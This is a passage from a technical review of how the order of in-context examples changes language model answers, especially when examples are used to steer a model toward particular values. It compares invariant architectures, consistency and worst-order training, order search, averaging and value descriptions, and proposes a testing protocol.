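f̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ

They then run the question without any examples, substitute the average at that layer, and let the model continue to its answer. The average is the same whatever order the examples are in, so their order doesn't affect the answer.

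The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-2 with four examples, averaged over ten sets of examples.

| Task | 7B, ordinary prompt | 7B, Batch-ICL | 13B, ordinary prompt | 13B, Batch-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 54.9 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 53.0 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| Does a sentence answer the question? | 50.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| News topics | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
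| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 40.5 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Batch-ICL improved every score except translation quality, which fell slightly, by 0.47 points for the smaller model and 0.25 for the larger one on a 100-point scale. But the ordinary scores are surprisingly low. GPT-2 with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 74.5% on film reviews in Lu and colleagues' experiments, well above either Llama-2 model here. The largest gain, on the paraphrase dataset, is also suspicious. About two-thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score about 67%. The 7B model scored 66.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across sets of examples, so it may have given the same answer almost every time.

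On film reviews, Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with every order of two to five examples. With five examples, the method beat 64% of the orders on the smaller model and 61% on the larger one. This makes it better than picking an order at random, but someone who could identify a good order would get better results by using that order instead.

Choosing the layer is also difficult. The researchers used 300 questions with known answers for each classification task, and people who steer values by example rarely have that many.

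Averaging may also be a poor way to overcome a strong default. Bayes' rule adds up the evidence, so three examples count for more than one. The wedding, funeral and farm examples raise the probability of the traditional persona from 0.10 to 0.50 under the probabilities invented earlier. Averaging their log-odds would raise it only to 0.19, and more examples of the same strength would not raise it further. The comparison is loose because Batch-ICL averages internal vectors, not log-odds. On news topics, the larger model's accuracy did rise with more examples, from 31.4% with four to 39.1% with 70. The smaller model's accuracy peaked at 39.4% with 20 examples and fell to 33.3% with 70.

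A variant lets the examples interact by repeating the averaging at later layers, so each run continues from a state that already reflects all the examples. On film reviews with four examples, ten rounds raised the 7B model's accuracy from 58.8% to 67.8% and the 13B model's from 70.2% to 76.3%. But the researchers picked the best layer separately for each question in this test, which required knowing the answers. The gains suggest that keeping the examples isolated loses something useful, but they don't show how much of it a real user could recover.

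### Letting examples inform one another

*Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an invariant method should let examples inform one another without leaking their answers. If every example can draw freely on the others, the wedding question's own "Yes" can reach it indirectly through the funeral example. The model can then look up the answer instead of working out how it follows from the question. Their method, InvICL, computes a representation of each example from only the other examples. The set of other examples is the same in any order, so the result is invariant. Fang and colleagues report that InvICL beat earlier methods, including ordinary prompting, on most benchmarks.

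A model that is invariant to the order of its examples from the start need not be less accurate. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained small models to infer a linear function from examples. A network that treats its inputs as a set did better than ordinary transformers when the test data differed from the training data, and transformers that gave every example the same position did best. Linear functions are far simpler than personas, but the order of the examples clearly carries no information about them.

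Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much isolation can reduce accuracy, in a test where the exchangeable parts were an image and a question about it. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy was 79.3% with ordinary processing, 56.5% when the image and question could not draw on each other, and 79.9% when each could draw on the other. The image and question shared position numbers in both altered versions. Two-way attention kept the theoretical guarantee and, for this model, avoided the loss of accuracy. Demonstrations probably depend on one another less than a question depends on its image. The study kept its demonstrations isolated, so it doesn't show whether two-way attention would help them.

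### Shared positions in late 2026

Cheng and colleagues' full method combines a design change with training. A frozen copy of the original model answers multiple-choice questions with the options in their usual order. A second copy, which processes the options in parallel, learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities, a technique called distillation. The training adjusts only the second copy's attention layers. Because the parallel design already handles order, the training never compares different orders and serves only to recover accuracy.

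The researchers tested the result on two tasks. In one, the model saw four examples, in each of the 24 possible orders, and then described the person in a photo. In the other, it saw three examples, in each of the six possible orders, and then answered questions about images. The table shows percentages before and after the change.

| Model and task | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Same answer in every order |
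|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, photos | 25.9 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 17.7 | 20.8 → 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, photos | 46.7 → 47.9 | 30.2 → 46.9 | 42.7 → 94.8 |
| InternVL3.5, photos | 56.2 → 55.0 | 46.9 → 53.1 | 65.6 → 91.7 |
| LLaVA, questions | 66.0 → 65.3 | 62.8 → 64.3 | 91.1 → 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions | 80.2 → 79.9 | 76.9 → 79.0 | 92.8 → 97.9 |
| InternVL3.5, questions | 83.6 → 83.3 | 80.7 → 82.9 | 93.7 → 99.0 |

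Consistency rose in every row, while average accuracy fell slightly in four rows and by 8 points in one. Distillation contributed almost nothing to these results, changing average accuracy by less than 0.7 points in each case compared with the new design alone. Across all the study's tasks, it added 2.8 points on average. Its effect may have been smaller here because the training put answer options, rather than demonstrations, in parallel.

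*Maya a1* by Khan and L (2026) also tests a parallel layout, but for answer options rather than demonstrations. In this layout, the options share a starting position and cannot draw on one another. The paper studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that picks an answer from a list without generating text. For 25.8% of 951 questions, at least one reordering of the options changed its answer. Training with the parallel layout reduced this to 0.5%.

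| Version of the model | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Trained, options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Trained, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Trained, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Training on similar questions without shuffling produced over half of the improvement. How much shuffling added is uncertain, because the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% across four training runs with it and from 8.6% to 13.8% across three runs without it. The parallel layout then removed nearly all of the remaining sensitivity, and its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than with shuffling.

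Khan and L also gave the models 12 options with identical descriptions, so that only position and an arbitrary label could influence the choice. The original model gave its most likely position 4.9 times the probability of its least likely. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training and 1.2 with the parallel layout. Shuffled training can therefore leave a bias that shows up only when the content does little to distinguish the options, as may happen with a finely balanced question about values.

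### Training for consistency

Xiang and colleagues began by comparing causal language models with prefix language models, which have no causal mask within the prompt. They gave each model ten examples per question in 20 random orders. They then counted the questions that the model answered correctly by majority vote but incorrectly for at least one order.

| Model | Type | Film reviews: right by vote | Film reviews: order-dependent | MMLU: right by vote | MMLU: order-dependent |
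|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Prefix | 48.9% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Prefix | 36.4% | 6.7% | 53.0% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | Prefix | 55.0% | 10.1% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Causal | 49.0% | 55.7% | 47.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Causal | 48.3% | 58.4% | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | Causal | 50.2% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 18.3% |

The prefix models were much less sensitive to example order on both tasks, but order still affected them because they encode position. On the film reviews, which had five possible labels, the least sensitive model, Flan-T5-XXL, was also the least accurate. Xiang and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference in sensitivity to the attention mask, but the two groups of models also differ in training data and in how their developers tuned them. Training the same model with each kind of mask would be a cleaner test.

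Removing the mask from a trained causal model would badly damage its performance, so the researchers kept it and added two training objectives. The first compares an example's vectors in different positions. If the wedding example comes first, the model processes it without information from the others. A frozen copy of the model processes the same examples in reverse order, with the wedding last. Training pulls the model's vectors for the wedding example towards the frozen copy's and away from their current values, which makes the loss "contrastive".

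The second objective, the consistency loss, compares the final token's vectors under m orders of the same examples:

consistency loss = Σᵢ [1 − cos(hᵢ, h̄)]

Here hᵢ is the vector under order i, h̄ is the average over the orders, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is zero when the vectors for all orders point in the same direction. Neither objective requires the right answers.

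The contrastive loss cut Llama-2-7B's order-dependent share on film reviews from 56.6% to 27.1%, and adding the consistency loss cut it to 15.9%. On pairs of possibly duplicate questions, the share fell from 74.9% to 37.1% and then to 9.5%. Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly in both cases. The benefit carried over to other numbers of examples but weakened. With 50 examples instead of the ten used in training, the share on film reviews fell only from 64.3% to 38.5%.

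The mask still stops a token from drawing on later tokens, so the researchers' claim that the contrastive loss lets it do so can't be literally true. The model can learn what later examples in a task usually contain, but not what a particular one contains. This may be enough for film reviews, where every prompt has the same task. It could be less useful for value steering, where the wedding example might come before more cases about tradition in one prompt and cases about family loyalty in another.

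### Training against the worst order

*PEARL* trains a model on the orders it handles worst. Ordinary training shows the model each set of examples in one or a few orders, so it may never meet a bad one. Chen and colleagues add a second, smaller network that looks for bad orders, and the two networks train against each other:

minimise over the model's weights [maximise over orders (loss on the answer)]

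The smaller network estimates, for each pair of examples, how much harder the task would become if they were swapped. It converts these estimates into probabilities over orders and samples one. The language model then learns to answer correctly under that order, while the smaller network learns to find harder orders. An extra term penalizes blurred mixtures of orders, which would garble the examples. After training, the developers discard the smaller network, so the language model needs only one ordinary pass per question.

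When the researchers exhaustively searched for the most damaging orders, the worst order scored at least 50% below the average order on more than half of the questions in one task and more than 80% in another. The score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so part of the drop could come from different phrasing. Adding examples raised the average score but could lower the worst one.

PEARL improved both average and worst-case scores on tasks that the model had not trained on, and the gains reached 24% to 40% when prompts were longer and contained more examples than in training. The method still provides no guarantee, because the smaller network may miss bad orders. It also requires correct answers for training, so to use it for value steering, someone would have to decide the right answer to Omar's question for each set of examples.

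### Remedies for value steering

The experiments described so far involve classification, exam questions, translation and images, not steering towards values. Xiang and colleagues say they studied tasks with definite answers and left open-ended generation for later.

Group Preference Optimization and few-shot steerable alignment with neural processes come closer to value steering because they treat known preferences as an unordered set. A neural process typically turns each observation into a vector, averages the vectors and predicts from the average, so the order of the observations can't affect the prediction. This guarantee covers only the component that treats the preferences as a set, so their order can still matter if they also appear as text in a language model's prompt.

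Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, study how well models adapt to individual people's answers and other varied data. They distinguish examples that remind a model of a skill it already has, such as translation, from examples that tell it something new, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. They call the ability to use this new information in-context steerability.

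Standard instruction tuning tends to weaken this ability. The researchers compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks that required steering. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On general tests of ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. One possible explanation is that instruction tuning gives a model strong defaults that a few examples can't overcome, like the prior in the log-odds sum.

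Their own training method gives the model a task description, followed by examples in random order, such as one respondent's answers to a series of questions. The model has to predict each answer from the ones before it, so it practises with no examples, then one, then two and so on. Shuffling also discourages order sensitivity, because order effects raise the expected loss, as Chlon and colleagues proved.

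In some held-out tests, the models had to predict an individual World Values Survey respondent's answers from up to about 20 of that person's other answers. The table shows accuracy, with the loss in brackets.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% (1.50) | 40.4% (4.10) | 42.6% (1.36) |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% (1.74) | 40.6% (4.35) | 44.3% (1.48) |
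| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% (1.57) | 39.4% (1.76) | 41.7% (1.42) |

The differences in accuracy are small, but the losses show a serious problem with the instruction-tuned Gemma's confidence. In natural logarithms, its loss of 4.10 means that it typically gave the respondent's actual answer a probability of about 1.7%. After Spectrum Tuning, the figure was about 26%. The instruction-tuned model's confidence also differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point after Spectrum Tuning.

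Across all the held-out multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning matched the base model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in three and fell short in two. The main version starts from base weights, so it mostly preserves what the base model could already do. But Spectrum Tuning can also undo damage from instruction tuning. When Sorensen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned weights, the average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.6 times that of the main version to 1.08 times. However, the resulting models perform about as well as base models on general tests of ability, which is usually worse than instruction-tuned models.

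Accuracy, loss and calibration don't measure whether predictions for a given respondent change when their earlier answers appear in another order. Shuffled training should help, but Laya, which was trained this way, still changed its answer on 7.2% of questions. Measuring the flip rate on the same survey data would show how much sensitivity remains.

### The same wrong answer in every order

A model can be unaffected by the order of its examples and still be steered badly by them. After Cheng and colleagues' changes, LLaVA gave the same description under all 24 orders for 95 of the 96 photos, but only 17 of those descriptions were right and the other 78 were wrong in every order. With ordinary processing, it was right in every order for only 14 photos, but its average accuracy was higher, at 25.9%. A user who picked one order arbitrarily would therefore have been more likely to get a correct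 description from the unmodified model.

The original Laya model also often gave the same wrong answer in every order. Of the 706 questions on which it never changed its answer, it got about 150 wrong. Averaging over orders can't correct these errors.

Training for consistency could make some errors permanent. Xiang and colleagues' consistency loss pulls the model's output for each order towards the average across orders, without checking which answer is right. If 12 of 20 orders lead to the wrong answer, training may lead the other eight to it too. Their order-dependence measure wouldn't detect this, because it covers only questions that the model gets right by majority vote. Majority-vote accuracy barely changed in their experiments, so such cases may have been rare, or offset by improvements elsewhere.

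Order invariance alone doesn't ensure that the examples will steer the model. In the earlier illustration with four examples, giving every position a weight of 1 makes their total strength 3.5 in any order. With a prior log-odds of −3, the target answer then has a probability of 0.62, whereas recency bias made it 0.65 or 0.38 depending on the order. With a prior of −6, the probability is 0.08, and reordering the examples can't raise it. The steerer then needs stronger examples, more of them, or a model whose defaults are easier to change.

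## Remedies in the prompt

Most people who steer a model can't retrain it or change how it processes a prompt, but they can choose which examples to send, in what order and how many times, or describe the value instead.

### Searching for a good order

The obvious remedy is to try several orders on questions with known answers and keep the best one. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on 1,000 development questions, then tested the best one on 500 separate questions. For comparison, they found the order that did best on the test questions, which a real user could not identify in advance.

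The chosen order reached 99% of that best order's accuracy on classification tasks and over 95% on tasks with written answers, such as maths problems. These percentages make the search look more effective than it was, because an average order already comes close to the best. On school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 58.9% with an average order, 61.3% with the chosen order and 62.5% with the best. The chosen order had 98% of the best order's accuracy, but the search gained only 2.4 of a possible 3.6 points. Averaged over the models and datasets in the paper's detailed results, the search gained 4.6 of a possible 5.6 points on classification and 1.8 of 3.8 on written answers. Part of the best order's lead on any one test is luck, though, so no search could gain all of it.

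Trying 128 orders on 1,000 questions takes 128,000 calls to the model. On classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to exceed 98% of the best accuracy, and using more than about 250 questions made little difference. Trying 32 orders on 250 questions takes 8,000 calls.

The winning orders did not transfer between two sets of maths problems. On the harder set, the order taken from the easier set scored 14.5%, against 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the best. But the two sets have different examples, so Li and colleagues presumably transferred only a pattern of positions, such as putting the alphabetically third example first. There is little reason to expect such a pattern to work on both sets. Someone steering a model's values would rather know whether an order of the wedding, funeral and farm examples that works for questions about careers also works for questions about religion.

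Random search covers a shrinking fraction of the orders as examples are added. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use the results of earlier trials to decide which orders to try next. Each example has a score θ, and the method builds an order by repeatedly drawing one of the examples that are left:

P(example i comes next) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

The sum runs over the examples not yet placed. This is a Plackett-Luce model. All scores start at zero, so every order is equally likely at first. In each of 15 rounds, the method tests 15 orders, keeps the best three and raises the scores of the examples that tend to come early in them. It then draws ten orders from the final model and picks the one that does best on held-out questions.

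The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over five classification datasets.

| Method | 4 examples | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 70.7 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Random search | 73.3 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Plackett-Luce search | 73.7 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 79.8 |

Random search, which tried the same number of orders, achieved about half or more of the gain at every length. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, so a cleverer search can improve little on random search. A single set of scores also can't capture that one example works best right after another. A version with four sets of scores partly can, but it performed about the same.

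Both searches relied on about 1,000 questions with known answers. Even someone with 250 trusted answers about values might do better to put them all in the prompt than to use them for a search.

A search can also choose an order that happens to suit the test questions rather than one that conveys the value. Suppose 128 orders each have an independent 80% chance of producing the intended answer to each question. On a key of 50 questions, the best of them would typically score about 93% by chance. Real scores vary less, because some questions are hard under every order, but the top-scoring order will still tend to do worse on new questions. If most of the key's answers are "Yes", the search will also favour any order that makes "Yes" more likely in general, whether or not the model has picked up the value.

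Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders of four examples without an answer key. They used automatically generated questions to measure each order's entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the labels, and kept the four orders with the highest entropy. In Batorski and Swoboda's tests on Llama with four examples, two versions of this method gained 1.0 and 1.6 points over the original order, compared with 2.6 for random search with a key. Evenly spread predictions are also a doubtful goal for values. If tradition calls for "Yes" on most of a user's questions, a model steered well toward tradition should answer "Yes" more often than "No".

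### Averaging over orders

Averaging needs no answer key. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) uses five shuffles of the same examples and adds up the probability of each possible answer y:

total(y) = p₁(y) + p₂(y) + … + p₅(y)

The researcher then picks the answer with the largest total across orders. If a score has a standard deviation of σ across orders, its average over k randomly drawn orders has a standard deviation of σ/√k. Averaging over 16 orders therefore reduces a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly the typical figure in Li and colleagues' grid, to 0.005, but requires 16 times as many model runs. Halving the standard deviation again, to 0.0025, would take 64 orders.

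The same rule applies to the probability of an answer to a single question, which is what matters to a user. In an invented example, the probability of "Yes" to Omar's question averages 0.55 across all orders of the examples, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a bell-shaped distribution.

| Orders averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40% |
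| 4 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 2% |

Averaging over a few orders does little for a close call like this one. When the orders are drawn at random, the average is exactly the same every time only if it covers all n! orders of the n examples. That takes six calls per question with three examples and 40,320 with eight, so exact invariance is practical for only the shortest steering prompts.

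A scheme that needs fewer calls rotates the examples, moving the first to the end each time, so that n calls put each example in each position once. In the simple sum with position weights, averaging the log-odds over these rotations would remove the order effect completely, because every example would get the same average weight. But a real model's output also depends on which examples are adjacent, and rotation leaves most neighbours in place.

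The best measurements of averaging come from research on the order of answer options. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared eight remedies on a small model that picks from a list of options in a single pass. They measured the drop from the model's average accuracy to the share of questions it got right under every order tested. Averaging 2, 4 and 8 random orders cut this drop from 10.4 points to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5. The square-root rule would give 7.4, 5.2 and 3.7, although a worst-case measure need not follow it. Average accuracy rose by up to 0.8 points. On an exam with mostly ten options per question, averaging over all the rotations left a drop of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for eight random orders. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because rotation keeps the options' relative order fixed.

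Calibration, which corrects the output probabilities and takes less compute, did not help. One version left the drop at 10.4 points and another raised it to 12.5. For each position, both versions apply the same correction to every question, so they can remove only a general preference for certain positions, but most of the sensitivity in this model was specific to the question.

Another approach gives each example its own prompt and averages the predictions. The order of the examples then has no effect, and the method takes only one call per example. But according to *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023), it usually does worse than a method that combines the examples, and it soon stops improving as examples are added. Batch-ICL has a similar weakness, since averaging doesn't add up evidence the way Bayes' rule does.

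Averaging also requires answers that a program can combine. If a provider hides the probabilities, the person steering the model can take a majority vote instead. If the answers are free text, someone has to sort them by verdict and show the user one from the majority.

Always sorting the examples alphabetically takes almost no effort and brings the flip rate for a given set to zero, but the answer still depends on an arbitrary order.

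### When irrelevant material changes the answer

Order sensitivity may come partly from material that has no bearing on the question. *Consider, Then Choose* tested this with questions that had 20 possible answers. The researchers had a model judge each option separately, then kept the three most likely options in place and shuffled the other 17. In Qwen3-8B's separate judgments, those 17 together had at most 0.1% of the probability on most questions, yet shuffling them changed 15.3% of its answers. It changed 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the top three changed about as many answers, 14.0% for Qwen and 7.2% for Gemma.

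The paper's remedy, Runoff, has two steps:

1. Score each option alone, and keep the smallest group of top options that has at least 99% of the probability and at least three members.
2. Rank these candidates by score, compare them in every rotation of that ranking, and average the log-probabilities.

Neither step uses the original order, so shuffling the options can't change the result if the model responds identically to identical requests. Across five datasets, shuffling changed none of Runoff's answers with Qwen or Gemma. With averaging over rotations of the full list, 11.6% of Qwen's answers and 7.1% of Gemma's still changed. For GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, the share of answers that changed fell from 13.2% with ordinary prompting to zero with Runoff, and accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.0%. With 20 options, Qwen took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with full rotations.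 Runoff's main drawback was on reasoning questions, where the shortlist sometimes missed the right answer and Gemma's accuracy was 3.1 points lower than with full rotations.

Someone steering a model could try something similar with examples by scoring each one's relevance to the user's question, keeping the best three and averaging over their six orders. The paper tests only answer options, where dropping a wrong one loses nothing that supports the right answer. Dropping examples that seem irrelevant could lose useful evidence, since an example about a funeral can bear on a career question.

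### Choosing a steadier set

The choice of examples can also reduce order sensitivity. The persona experiments support using examples that all agree with the target, and the order of these examples should also matter less if they are about equally strong. Adding hundreds of examples makes classification more stable, but *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* gives no reason to expect the same when the examples contain reasoning.

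Relevance and variety may help too. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* compared ways of choosing three examples and scored each set in all six orders. On two datasets, the paper's own method, which favours diverse examples, had the highest median score and the narrowest spread. For value steering, this might mean choosing examples that cover different parts of life but express the same value.

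A set of examples that is less sensitive to order doesn't necessarily perform better. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, looked for examples that work well wherever they appear. They drew 20 examples, put them in 20 random orders, and measured accuracy as they added the examples one at a time. After five such trials, they rated each example by the average accuracy when it was included, relative to the other examples in its trial. They then built one set from the six highest-rated examples and another from the six lowest-rated.

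On the one dataset tested, with Llama-2-13B, accuracy varied less across orders with either set than with randomly chosen examples. But the random examples gave higher accuracy whenever the prompt contained more than one example. With the worst set, accuracy stayed close to the model's accuracy with no examples, which suggests that the set hardly affected the model.

The experiment also shows why a single test with a fixed number of examples can be misleading. Average accuracy levelled off after about eight examples, but accuracy for individual orders kept fluctuating up to 20 examples.

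### Replacing the examples with a description

Someone steering a model can also ask it to reason before it answers, for instance about what the examples have in common. The evidence on reasoning is mixed and again comes from tests that change the order of answer options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that reasoning first raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU by 7.3 points and lowered its flip rate from 20.3% to 13.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but its flip rate stayed above 50%.

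A more thorough version of this idea has a model write down the value once and then uses the description instead of the examples. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much this loses. One model read a person's ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and wrote a short profile of the values behind them. A second model used the profile to predict the same person's other ratings. The share of information that the profile preserves is

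share kept = (L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_examples)

where L₀ is the prediction loss with no information about the person, and the other two terms are the losses with the profile and with the original examples. If examples reduce the loss from 0.70 to 0.60, a profile that keeps 70% of the information reduces it to 0.63.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the examples' predictive information on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The original examples still predicted best. Demographic details generally helped little, except on political opinions, where party affiliation was informative.

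Removing order effects may not justify the loss of up to 30%. A stronger reason to use a description is that people can read it. Someone steering the model who sees "puts family first" in a profile meant to express tradition can correct it, whereas three examples leave that ambiguity hidden.

A description doesn't entirely remove the order problem, because the model that writes it still reads the examples in some order. Comparing profiles generated from several orders would show whether this matters. Sorensen and colleagues leave open how the choice and number of ratings affect the results, and how a model handles conflicting values in one profile. They also fine-tuned the predicting model for each kind of input, so the 70% figure may not hold for someone who pastes a profile into an ordinary chat. In Choi and Li's persona tests, which used no such training, a one-sentence description did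 somewhat worse than three random examples.

The selection and wording of descriptions also affect a model's responses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found that naming two relevant values worked better than describing all 19 values in a person's profile. Removing the part of the prompt that named values to play down made the responses fit the person less well. The position of a description may matter too, because some moral verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions.

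### Prompts compared with activation steering and fine-tuning

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment also shows how much someone steering a model loses by having access only to the prompt. They took 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and wrote advice questions in which two values conflict. For each question, a classifier rated the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiplied this rating by the person's score for that value, measured relative to the person's own average, and used the two values with the highest results as targets.

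They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with a description, activation steering, fine-tuning or a combination. Fine-tuning trained a small add-on to the model for each value. A second model rated which values each response expressed. The table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's priorities, where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows a third model's logic rating, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the person's values | Logic |
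|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Description of all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Description of the two target values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and two-value description | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and two-value description | 0.522 | 3.41 |

A good description did about as well as fine-tuning alone and better than activation steering alone. Adding either method to the description improved the match considerably but made the arguments worse, according to the model judge. Human raters also gave the best-matching method a lower logic score than the unsteered model, but the gap was much smaller (3.88 against 4.10).

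People noticed less of the steering than the correlations suggest. When 51 participants rated how strongly responses expressed the target values on a six-point scale, the two-value description raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62. The main measure may also favour the two-value description over the full profile, because it counts only the values relevant to each question, and the two-value method selects from those same values.

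None of the eight methods puts examples in the prompt, so the study doesn't show how steering by example compares with the rest. But activation steering does use examples, in pairs where one response expresses a value and the other doesn't. If the steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two, as is common, the order of the pairs can't affect it.

Values such as power and achievement were the hardest to steer the model towards under every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with its cautious, prosocial defaults. A prompt that works well for one value may therefore fail for its opposite.

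### A test protocol

Most of these remedies reduce order sensitivity but don't remove it. Those that do, such as always sorting the examples or giving each example its own prompt, can still steer the model badly. The following test suits a prompt with yes/no answers.

1. Write 100 new questions, half of which call for "Yes" under the target value, and include some close calls. Leave out any question that helped to select the examples or their order.
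2. Make a second version of the prompt that favours the opposite value by reversing the answer to every example. The wedding, funeral and farm examples would then favour personal choice.
3. With three examples, use all six orders. With eight, use eight orders that put every example in every position once, preferably not simple rotations, and add one order with all the "Yes" examples first and one with all the "No" examples first.
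4. Run both versions of the prompt in every order, then repeat one order of each without changes.
5. For each version, report the average score, the flip rate between orders, the flip rate between identical runs and the score of the worst order tested.

With ten orders, this takes 2,000 calls plus 200 for the repeats. If m of the P orders give "Yes" to a question, the share of pairs of orders that disagree on it is

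2m(P − m) / [P(P − 1)]

The flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that produce different answers to a question, averaged over all the questions. A question with seven "Yes" answers and three "No" answers contributes 47%. Khan and L instead count a question as flipped if any order changes its answer. That figure can only rise as more orders are tried, so researchers should state which definition they use. Khan and L also point out that ambiguous questions keep the flip rate above zero, so comparisons between prompts or models should use the same questions.

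The score and the flip rate need to be considered separately. In Hanna and Feng's tests, having GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions before seeing the options cut its flip rate by 7.6 points without significantly changing its accuracy.

Testing both directions shows whether the examples steer the model at all. Suppose the model gives the traditional answer to 80 of the 100 questions with the original prompt and to 76 with the reversed one. The small difference shows that most of the 80 traditional answers reflect the model's default rather than steering. The worst order can also differ between the two directions, because an order that ends with "No" in one version ends with "Yes" in the other.
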